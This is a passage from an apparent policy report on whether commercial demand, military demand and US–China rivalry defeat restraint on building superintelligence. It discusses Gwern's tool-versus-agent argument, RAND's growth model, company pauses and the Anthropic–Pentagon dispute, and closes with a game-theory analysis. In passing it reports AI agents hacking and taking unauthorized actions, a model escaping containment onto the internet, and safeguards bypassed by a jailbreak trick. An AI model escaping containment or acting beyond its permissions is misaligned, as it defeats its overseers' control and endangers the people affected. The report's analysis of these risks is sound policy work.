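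Developers can track the measure during training. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much more dangerous without crossing a threshold. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores.

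OpenAI comes closest to the Statement's conditions when it discusses recursive self-improvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes it as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, and that the decision must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". The Statement sets much the same two conditions for building superintelligence, but would enforce them through a legal ban.

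A safety case also covers only one system in one setting, so no single safety case could justify lifting a ban on all systems above some level of ability. Scientists could instead agree on how to judge safety cases, and each developer would then need a safety case that passes. In effect, a licensing system would replace the ban.

The method would need a record of successful predictions to earn that agreement. Before each new model, developers would predict how it would behave, which safeguards might fail and how easily people could monitor it, and independent scientists would compare the forecasts with the results. Several generations of accurate forecasts would be a good reason to trust the next one, but a weaker reason if the next system were far more capable than any before it. OpenAI did not foresee the attack on Hugging Face or the failures of its long-running model, so the record would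 have to start after 2026.

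## Whether commercial demand defeats restraint

A company that sells only tools, or holds a model back until it is safe, may lose customers to a rival that does neither. If the losses are large, few companies will hold back for long, and governments that try to make them will face rich, determined opponents. This pressure depends on how much more customers will pay for autonomous systems than for tools. The companies' behaviour in 2026 also gives some evidence of what they do when restraint costs them money.

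### Why agents are worth more

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that people will choose agent AIs over tool AIs because agents are worth more and will also become more intelligent.

The economic half of the argument is that a company gains more by removing the person from a process as AI improves. It uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If the human step takes a fraction *h* of the original time, no improvement elsewhere can make the whole process more than 1/*h* times as fast. Suppose an analyst takes nine hours to prepare a purchasing plan and a manager takes one hour to approve it. Dropping the approval would save 10% of the time. If AI cuts the analyst's nine hours to one minute, the approval takes 60 of the remaining 61 minutes, and dropping it would make the process about 60 times as fast.

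Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay, speeding up the program can at most double the speed of trading, and the firm will lose trades to faster rivals. Trading firms therefore keep people out of most decisions. In 2012, faulty software at one such firm, Knight Capital, placed bad orders that lost it over $400 million in under an hour.

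People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The argument from speed is convincing for trading, but much weaker where the rest of the work is slow. If a drug trial takes three years, an extra hour for approval hardly matters. The chess example also leaves out the need to check an AI's goals, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess. A pharmacist who approves an AI's orders is also checking that the AI is pursuing what the hospital wants, so she could be worth employing even if she never improved its arithmetic.

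### Why agents may become more intelligent

Gwern also argues that a system learns better if it can choose its own data, computation and experiments. Suppose researchers plan to test a drug on 1,000 patients. If they check the results as they arrive, they may have a clear answer after 300 and can test something else on the other 700. A system that decides what to look at next has the same advantage over one that learns from whatever data people give it. It can also use more computation on hard questions than on easy ones, and help design its successor.

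He also gives a short proof that the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool, as long as the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The reason is that an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, which makes it a tool.

But many of the actions Gwern has in mind take place inside the computer. For example, he counts as an action a network's "attention", which is how it concentrates on the relevant parts of a text or picture. A system that directs its own attention and then prints an answer is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Such examples are good reasons to let a system control its own computation, but not to let it send emails or place orders. Experiments in the outside world do require action beyond the computer. A person can easily approve each experiment if it takes a week to run, but approval becomes a serious handicap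 when the system could run thousands a minute.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, replies that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict fixed data. Developers can show a network trillions of examples of text without waiting for results. If the network instead had to try an action and wait one second for each result, a trillion consecutive trials would take more than 30,000 years. Barak estimated that prediction took 99.9% of the computation behind models such as GPT-3.5, and that the training that turned the predictor into a useful chatbot added little. Gwern partly agrees, calling trial and error a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

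The 99.9% figure is probably too high for 2026 models, because developers now put much more computation into reinforcement learning. Even if it is right, it supports the case for tools less than it seems to. If a predictor costs $1 billion to train and the rest of the work costs $1 million, a company that sells only the predictor has already paid nearly all the cost of building an agent. Barak's reply therefore weakens the argument about intelligence but strengthens the economic one. He doesn't deny that people will build agents or find them useful.

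### RAND's two worlds

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, estimates how much an economy would lose by doing without agents. His report for RAND, an American research organisation, compares a Tool World, where AI only assists people, with an Agent World, where it can replace them. He calculates their output as follows:

Tool World: *Y* = *K*<sup>α</sup> × (*A* × *H*)<sup>1−α</sup>

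Agent World: *Y* = *K*<sup>α</sup> × (*A* × (*H* + ω*N*))<sup>1−α</sup>

*Y* is the economy's output, *K* its stock of machines and buildings, *A* its level of technology and *H* the number of human workers. *N* is the number of AI agents, each of which does the work of ω people, with ω between 1 and 10. Sytsma sets α at 0.35, so doubling the workforce multiplies output by 2<sup>0.65</sup>, an increase of about 57%, even without new machines. In Tool World the workforce can grow only as fast as the population. In Agent World people can add workers by buying computers, which get 15% cheaper each year until their price reaches a floor.

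Technology improves through research, and new ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, AI agents do research themselves, and each does the work of 1 to 20 people. From some year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can also start to grow faster than the hardware they run on.

Sytsma simulated the years 2025 to 2045 a thousand times, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges.

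| World | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean GDP in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. By 2045 its GDP was on average about 3.6 times Tool World's.

The mean is higher than the median because agents caused explosive growth in a few runs. If five runs had gaps of 1, 2, 2.6, 3 and 10.4 points, the median would be 2.6, but the last run would raise the mean to 3.8. Explosive runs distort the GDP figure of 3.6 even more, because growth compounds. Twenty years at the mean rates of 5.8% and 2.0% would make Agent World only about 2.1 times as rich as Tool World. At the median rates it would be about 1.65 times as rich, which is still a large difference and a better guide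 to a typical run than 3.6.

Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 points a year. In those runs, the agents were inefficient and there was too little computing power to run many of them. The model's most important number is how many agents a given amount of computing power can support. Sytsma calls his range for it highly speculative, and the upper end is a thousand times the lower end.

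His Tool World also looks too pessimistic. After 20 years of AI tools, it is only 3% richer than a world with no AI, largely because he assumes population limits its growth. If Michael Webb is right that tools could power decades of remarkable growth, the gap between Tool World and a world with autonomous AI is much smaller.

Sytsma also assumes that agents are safe and do what people want, and that workers who lose their jobs move smoothly into other roles. Accidents, or a chance of losing control, would reduce the average benefit of Agent World and so reduce what people give up by avoiding it. His estimate of that loss is therefore too high if agents are less safe than he assumes, but it could be too low if agents transform research in ways the model leaves out.

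He calculates that Tool World's greater safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output, depending on how much people dislike risk, to make up for the growth lost by 2045. He calls this threshold relatively modest, because preventing human extinction would plausibly be worth far more. If the growth gap continues after 2045, the threshold rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times 2025 output.

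The gains in the model depend heavily on how much research people let agents take over. Economies in which agents made up less than a quarter of researchers gained little, while those in which they made up at least 90% were growing more than 25 percentage points faster than Tool World by 2045. A rule that kept people in charge of most research might therefore give up much of the benefit, even if it let agents do everything else. That would make any compromise between the two worlds harder to maintain.

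But this benefit goes to the whole economy, and in most runs Agent World takes 10 to 15 years to pull clearly ahead. Few companies plan that far in advance. Companies sell agents because customers will pay for them now.

### What customers are buying

*Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investment site, puts Anthropic's revenue at about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. According to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), the broker GF Securities estimated that annualized revenue had reached about $81 billion by the end of October. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) attributes much of this growth to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which suggests that customers want AI that does the work as well as AI that gives advice.

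OpenAI's figures are less certain. According to The Paypers, a source told Reuters in October that the company was earning $50 billion a year and expected to reach $70 billion by the end of December. But Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, had already reported nearly that much in September.

A coding agent speeds up only one step in producing software. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it. By Amdahl's law, faster coding increases a company's output by less than it increases the amount of code, which gives the company a reason to automate the other steps too.

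Checking an AI agent's work can take longer than doing the job without it. Suppose a job takes a person 40 hours, and checking each of an agent's attempts takes eight. If the agent succeeds half the time, it needs two attempts on average, so 16 hours of checking replace 40 hours of work. If it succeeds one time in 20, checking takes 160 hours on average, and the customer would do better to hire a person. This helps explain why coding agents sold well first, since programmers can test code automatically. Unreliability therefore limits demand for agents, but this limit weakens as they improve.

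Fear has not kept many buyers away so far. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists hacking incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all disclosed between July and September 2026. Anthropic's revenue still rose 47% in that quarter. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) notes that growth had slowed sharply from the quarter before, when revenue more than doubled. Nervous customers might explain some of the slowdown, but a company already earning billions would find it hard to keep doubling anyway.

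### The companies' record

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). This is the clearest evidence that competition weakens restraint, because the exception applies when a pause would hurt the company most. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the exception might apply most of the time.

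Four months later Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. OpenAI believed that democratic governments should set the rules, "not private companies acting alone", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Neither company committed to stopping. After the summer's incidents became public, both companies paused some of their work.

| Company and date | What it held back | How long | What prompted it |
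|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models, and new product features | Several weeks for the training | Two incidents reported in late July |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model got onto the internet |
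| OpenAI, 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Safety concerns raised by its researchers |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

The companies chose all of these pauses themselves and decided when to end them. Anthropic's summer pause applied to the training environments it considered riskiest. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet certain security conditions before returning to its old job. Such conditions are better than a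 fixed date because they tie the end of the pause to a result, although Anthropic set them itself.

OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the costliest decision. The company had already paid to train the model and gave up whatever customers would have spent on it, though it could still sell GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic gave up new features during its summer pause, but its revenue for the quarter still rose. A pause in training costs little at first because the company keeps selling its existing models. The loss comes months later if a rival releases something better.

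These pauses show that competition does not always prevent companies from slowing down voluntarily, but they are weak evidence that companies would accept a large loss. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused around August, so neither gave the other much of an advantage. All the pauses in training were also far shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants the industry to gain. No leading company has stopped for a year while its closest rival carried on, which would be a real test of whether it would accept such a loss.

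Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. He also admits that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom. Both claims are plausible, because a company can make real sacrifices and still refuse the one that would make it fall behind the frontier.

### After the share listing

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in a public offering. Ordinary shareholders can't force it to hurry. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the seven founders control 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. But the founders own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so they would personally lose a great deal if the shares collapsed.

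Anthropic's commitments to suppliers may matter more than its shareholders. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. At its third-quarter rate, it would bring in about $68 billion a year, and it made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could easily survive a six-week delay. A two-year pause would be harder to survive, because its commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. To pay for them it has to keep growing, and for that it will probably need better models.

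Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced the six-week delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. They had fallen to $73.85 the week before, below the $83 offer price.

The share price shows only that investors didn't punish a short delay in the first weeks after the listing, not that they reward restraint. The shares joined a major MSCI stock index at the end of the same day, which obliged funds that track the index to buy them. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions rumours of strong November revenue and reports of a forthcoming announcement about encryption. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that the delay did not affect any model that Anthropic was selling. Investors may react differently if Amodei extends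 the delay and a competitor takes the lead.

Some commercial pressure also favours restraint, because a company that depends on a small number of skilled people has to care what they think. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement. However, the listing has made thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper, which gives them a reason to want the company to keep growing.

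### Whether full automation is inevitable

Mechanize, a start-up that sells training environments for AI agents, argued in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that economic incentives make the full automation of work inevitable. In its view, AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that merely helps them, so somebody will build it. It argued that people can choose only whether to hasten the change or wait for others to bring it about. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but many people with no such interest hold similar views.

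Gwern is more cautious. He thinks there will always be pressure to adopt agents, but regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop their adoption. His position is more defensible, because what customers want depends partly on who pays when something goes wrong.

Suppose an agent saves a firm $50 on every order it handles, but one order in 10,000 causes $1 million of damage to somebody else. The damage averages $100 per order. The firm will buy the agent if the victims bear that cost. If the law makes the firm pay, the agent loses it $50 per order, and a tool with a human approver becomes the better purchase. Liability rules like those Aguirre proposes could therefore reduce demand for dangerous agents without banning them, most effectively when the harms are common enough for insurers to price.

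Mechanize's argument also relies too heavily on competition. Competition is a good reason to expect that one company can't hold back alone for long, but a law would bind its competitors too. American drug companies compete fiercely, yet none may sell a new medicine without approval. AI companies can lobby against such a law, and those now worth more than a trillion dollars can afford to do so for years. But Amodei has asked Congress for limits on the whole industry, partly because Anthropic can't hold back for long by itself.

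People have also given up profitable technologies. Germany closed its last three nuclear power stations in 2023, although they still worked and customers still wanted the electricity. But Germans could get electricity from other sources, and many other countries kept their reactors. AI tools might adequately replace agents in some kinds of work but not in others. Germany also ran little risk that countries with more reactors would use them to dominate it, whereas governments may believe that rivals would use superintelligence to dominate them.

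## Whether military demand defeats restraint

Holding back is riskier for an army, which may lose a war, than for a company, which may lose customers. Some people therefore think military demand will defeat any attempt at restraint. They argue that autonomy makes weapons faster, more numerous and harder to jam, so no armed force will let only its rivals have it. They add that once governments have autonomous AI for defence, nobody will be able to withhold it in general.

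### The case for autonomous weapons

A missile flying just above the sea at 300 metres a second may come into a warship's view 25 kilometres away, which gives the crew about 80 seconds. If ten arrive together, no officer has time to approve each shot. Since about 1980, navies have therefore used guns that can find and fire at missiles by themselves.

Autonomy also reduces the number of people needed to operate drones. Flying 5,000 drones takes 5,000 trained pilots if each drone needs its own, but only 100 people if one person can supervise 50 drones. Most pilots steer their drones by radio, so an enemy can stop a drone by jamming the signal. A drone that recognises its target without help can continue its mission despite the jamming.

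Even people who want limits on military AI accept much of this. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) calls the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and says fully autonomous weapons may prove critical too.

The claim that nobody could withhold military AI in general is weaker. Governments have mostly kept nuclear weapons from everyone else, and most have renounced biological weapons. AI is harder to contain because people can copy software. But armed forces buy frontier models from companies, so a law that stopped the companies would leave the armed forces much less to buy, unless the government exempted its own projects.

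### Narrow weapons and general systems

A drone that hunts tanks needs to recognise vehicles and steer, but not to write software, persuade anyone or design its successor. On Aguirre's scale it is highly autonomous but narrow, so an army could have all the advantages above without superintelligence. Such weapons may be a bad idea for other reasons, but a ban on superintelligence would not affect them.

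Armed forces want general systems too. Amodei lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the ways the American military was already using Claude. The AI can work as a tool in the first two, because an officer can read a report or plan before acting on it. But an agent is better at hacking if it is skilled, adaptable and free to act without waiting. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, the company's Mythos Preview model can find software flaws and link them together by itself.

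A superintelligent system might also invent better weapons of every kind. This is probably the best military reason to want one, but it is a weak reason to let the system act alone. Jamming can cut operators off from a weapon in battle, but it isn't a problem in a laboratory, where engineers usually have time to check a design before they build it.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, insisted on using Claude without some of Anthropic's restrictions. It said it would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use". On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

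He gave different reasons for the two refusals. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democracy even where it was legal. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current AI was too unreliable, and he had offered to help the department improve it. He was therefore willing to supply such weapons eventually.

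The department threatened to cancel Anthropic's contract, worth $200 million according to Tom's Hardware. It also threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. According to Scientific American, a senior official had already told Axios that the administration would make Anthropic "pay a price".

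Anthropic received the designation on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the designation covered only work done directly for the department, and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost until the department had replaced it.

Because the department had relied on two statutes, Anthropic challenged it in two courts, which reached opposite results.

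| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk under the statute | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Unlawful, and a punishment for Anthropic's public statements | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| Result | A permanent injunction against that designation | The department can exclude Claude from its contracts |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Washington court distinguished the California ruling without rejecting it, because the second statute is broader. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude would not answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation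 would break its terms of use. The department feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malice.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the exclusion remains in force while that request is pending. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

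The two sides still disagree about what Anthropic refused. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said on 20 November that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader ban than Amodei's two exceptions. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as saying the department no longer uses Claude for "war activities". It also cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

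### What one company can withhold

Anthropic could afford to refuse. It grew quickly despite its exclusion, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was taking in roughly $200 million a day. The exclusion cost it more than the contract, because the department's other suppliers also had to stop using Claude in their work for the department. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars, though no court has confirmed the figure.

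But the department still had another source of frontier models after the refusal. It announced a deal with OpenAI at about the same time as the sanction against Anthropic. The reported use of Claude in the Iran war suggests that a good model is hard to replace quickly, which gives its developer some temporary bargaining power. That power shrinks as soon as a competitor offers a model that is nearly as good.

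The Washington ruling also makes refusal riskier for other companies. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) says the ruling could let the government use a law associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions conflict with military needs. A small firm that depended on defence contracts would probably give in.

Unlike Anthropic, Congress could ban fully autonomous weapons. The department asked for every *lawful* use, so a ban would bind it whichever company supplied the model. A ban wouldn't bind China, however, and many people in Washington oppose restraint for that reason.

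### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* gives the argument from rivalry in detail. It predicts AI powerful enough to transform the economy and the balance of power by 2028, and describes two ways the competition between the United States and China could go. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces.

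Anthropic thinks the outcome depends mostly on chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones by smuggling chips and renting computers abroad. They also use distillation, collecting an American model's answers through fake accounts and training their own models on them. Anthropic wants the US government to stop all three.

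The essay gives two main reasons for keeping ahead. Authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could remove that need. A country with a better model could also gain a military advantage within weeks, for example in choosing targets or finding software flaws. China's army already uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

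Anthropic adds that a close race would tempt companies to skip safety tests and make governments afraid to regulate. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

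Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, so it would profit from its own advice. The evidence about chips is still a good reason to think America could lengthen its lead. But a longer lead would also make it safer to slow down. With a 24-month lead, American companies could pause for a year and still be about a year ahead, whereas with a six-month lead they would end the pause six months behind. The argument is therefore strongest against an American pause that starts now and doesn't include China.

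Anthropic also expects a continuing contest and rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. This seems to conflict with Trump's claim that whoever wins superintelligence wins. If no one can win permanently, a temporary pause would do less harm.

### What China is aiming for

The evidence that China's government is racing to build superintelligence is thin. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and is mainly about using AI throughout the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not tried to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state effort would require.

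Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, do want AGI. But Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body that can interact with the physical world.

Public plans are weak evidence about secret ones, and Chinese companies may be spending less because they can't buy enough chips. The lack of an effort to pool computing power is better evidence, since a government rushing to build superintelligence would have good reason to pool it. China seems to want AI for its factories and army but not to have committed to superintelligence. Its companies might still build superintelligence without that commitment, and its government could change its mind.

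Many Americans who promote the race stand to gain from it. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that America had to "win the AI War". His company had received a $249 million defence deal in 2022. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer recounts that in 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch".

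The article discloses that Transformer's main funder also funded two research organisations that helped shape President Biden's policy of restricting chip exports to China. People can profit from a claim that is true, so the article's evidence about lobbying is only a reason to check what Americans say about China. Its evidence about Chinese plans and spending does give reason to doubt those claims.

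The race could also become real because people believe in it. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the new US AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

### Weapons that obey

Commanders need weapons they can control. The department's own case against Claude depends on this need, because the department feared that the model might refuse in the middle of an operation. If that risk is too great, a superintelligent system that nobody could control would be a far greater one, and the armed forces that deployed it might be its first victims.

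Commanders can weigh an ordinary weapon's unreliability against the alternatives. If an autonomous drone misidentifies one target in 100, it will attack about 50 wrong targets in 5,000 strikes, which a commander can compare with the mistakes human crews make. Nobody could make a similar comparison for superintelligence if recovery from its first serious failure might be impossible.

This gives armed forces a good reason to reject a system they know they can't control, but it protects less against a system they wrongly believe they can control. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents got out of a test meant to contain them. A government that expected to lose a war might also accept risks it would refuse in peacetime.

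Perfect obedience would be dangerous too. Amodei argues that fully autonomous weapons, without proper oversight, cannot be relied on to show the judgement of professional soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so a government with perfectly obedient weapons would need fewer people's consent to use force against its own citizens.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Chinese and American officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet saying they had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents.

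Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November he expected the US and China to share methods of testing advanced models before release. He said the channel between them would let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. Officials had yet to settle how the channel would work when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

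After that meeting, Bessent announced something closer to restraint. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), saying only that Xi wanted the countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

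Even as Bessent described it, the agreement would permit a great deal. He did not define a major military action or mention inspections, and one officer's approval of an attack by 1,000 drones would count as human involvement. The agreement covers how armed forces use AI, so either country could build superintelligence without breaking it. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology.

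Even so, each leader has his own reason to keep the promise, because both want people in command. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent's version would extend that principle to other major operations.

The rivalry continues alongside the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the leaders are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

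The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wants them to go much further. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* calls for a détente based on AI arms control, like the one in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals while remaining rivals. Ferguson thinks it would also reduce the pressure on American companies to compete ruthlessly. The comparison is encouraging because those governments distrusted each other at least as much as Washington and Beijing do now. But they did not sign their first treaty limiting their arsenals until 1972, ten years after the Cuban Missile Crisis had nearly led to nuclear war.

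## What game theory says about stable restraint

A détente over superintelligence would last only as long as neither government expected to gain by breaking it while the other kept to it. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a stable pair of choices like this is a Nash equilibrium. A race can also be a Nash equilibrium, because two countries that are already racing may each lose by being the only one to stop.

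Many people who think restraint is hopeless see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Others see a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would. Reassurance is enough for restraint in a trust dilemma, but it doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that knows its rival has stopped still gains by racing.

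### A two-state example

The following example was made for this report and is simpler than the published models. Two equally capable states each decide whether to race or pause. Pausing here means going no faster than safety allows, so one of them still eventually builds superintelligence. If both pause, each has an even chance of building it first. If only one races, it wins. Each racer independently has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both states.

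A safe win pays 1 and a safe loss pays 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. If *W* is 0.5, the loser gets half as much as the winner, perhaps because it can buy the medicines that the winner invents. A catastrophe pays −*C*. With *W* at 1, a state can expect these payoffs:

| What happens | *C* = 2 | *C* = 2.5 | *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
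| It races and its rival pauses | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| It pauses and its rival races | −0.30 | −0.38 | −0.45 |
| Both states race | −0.19 | −0.33 | −0.47 |

For example, a lone racer wins safely 85% of the time, so if *C* is 2, its expected payoff is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55. If both states race, the chance that neither causes a catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, and each state wins in half of those cases.

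When *C* is 2, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 2.5, each does better by matching its rival, so they are in a trust dilemma. When *C* is 3, each does better by pausing whatever its rival does. The boundaries between these cases are at about 2.33 and 2.83. If *W* is 0.5, they fall to about 0.67 and 0.92, because a state that finds losing more tolerable has less reason to gamble.

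The 15% risk matters as much as the winner's advantage. If each racer had only a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the boundaries with *W* at 1 would rise to 9 and 9.5. Safety research can therefore make restraint less stable. With *C* at 2.5, cutting each racer's risk from 15% to 5% turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. The total risk from a race would fall from 28% to just under 10%, which is much safer if the states were going to race anyway but more dangerous if they would otherwise have paused.

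This complicates the proposal in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) that countries share what they learn about alignment. The United States did something similar when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains when a rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share. The proposal is still good, but it works better alongside an agreement to hold back than in place of one.

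### Why near-parity raises the danger

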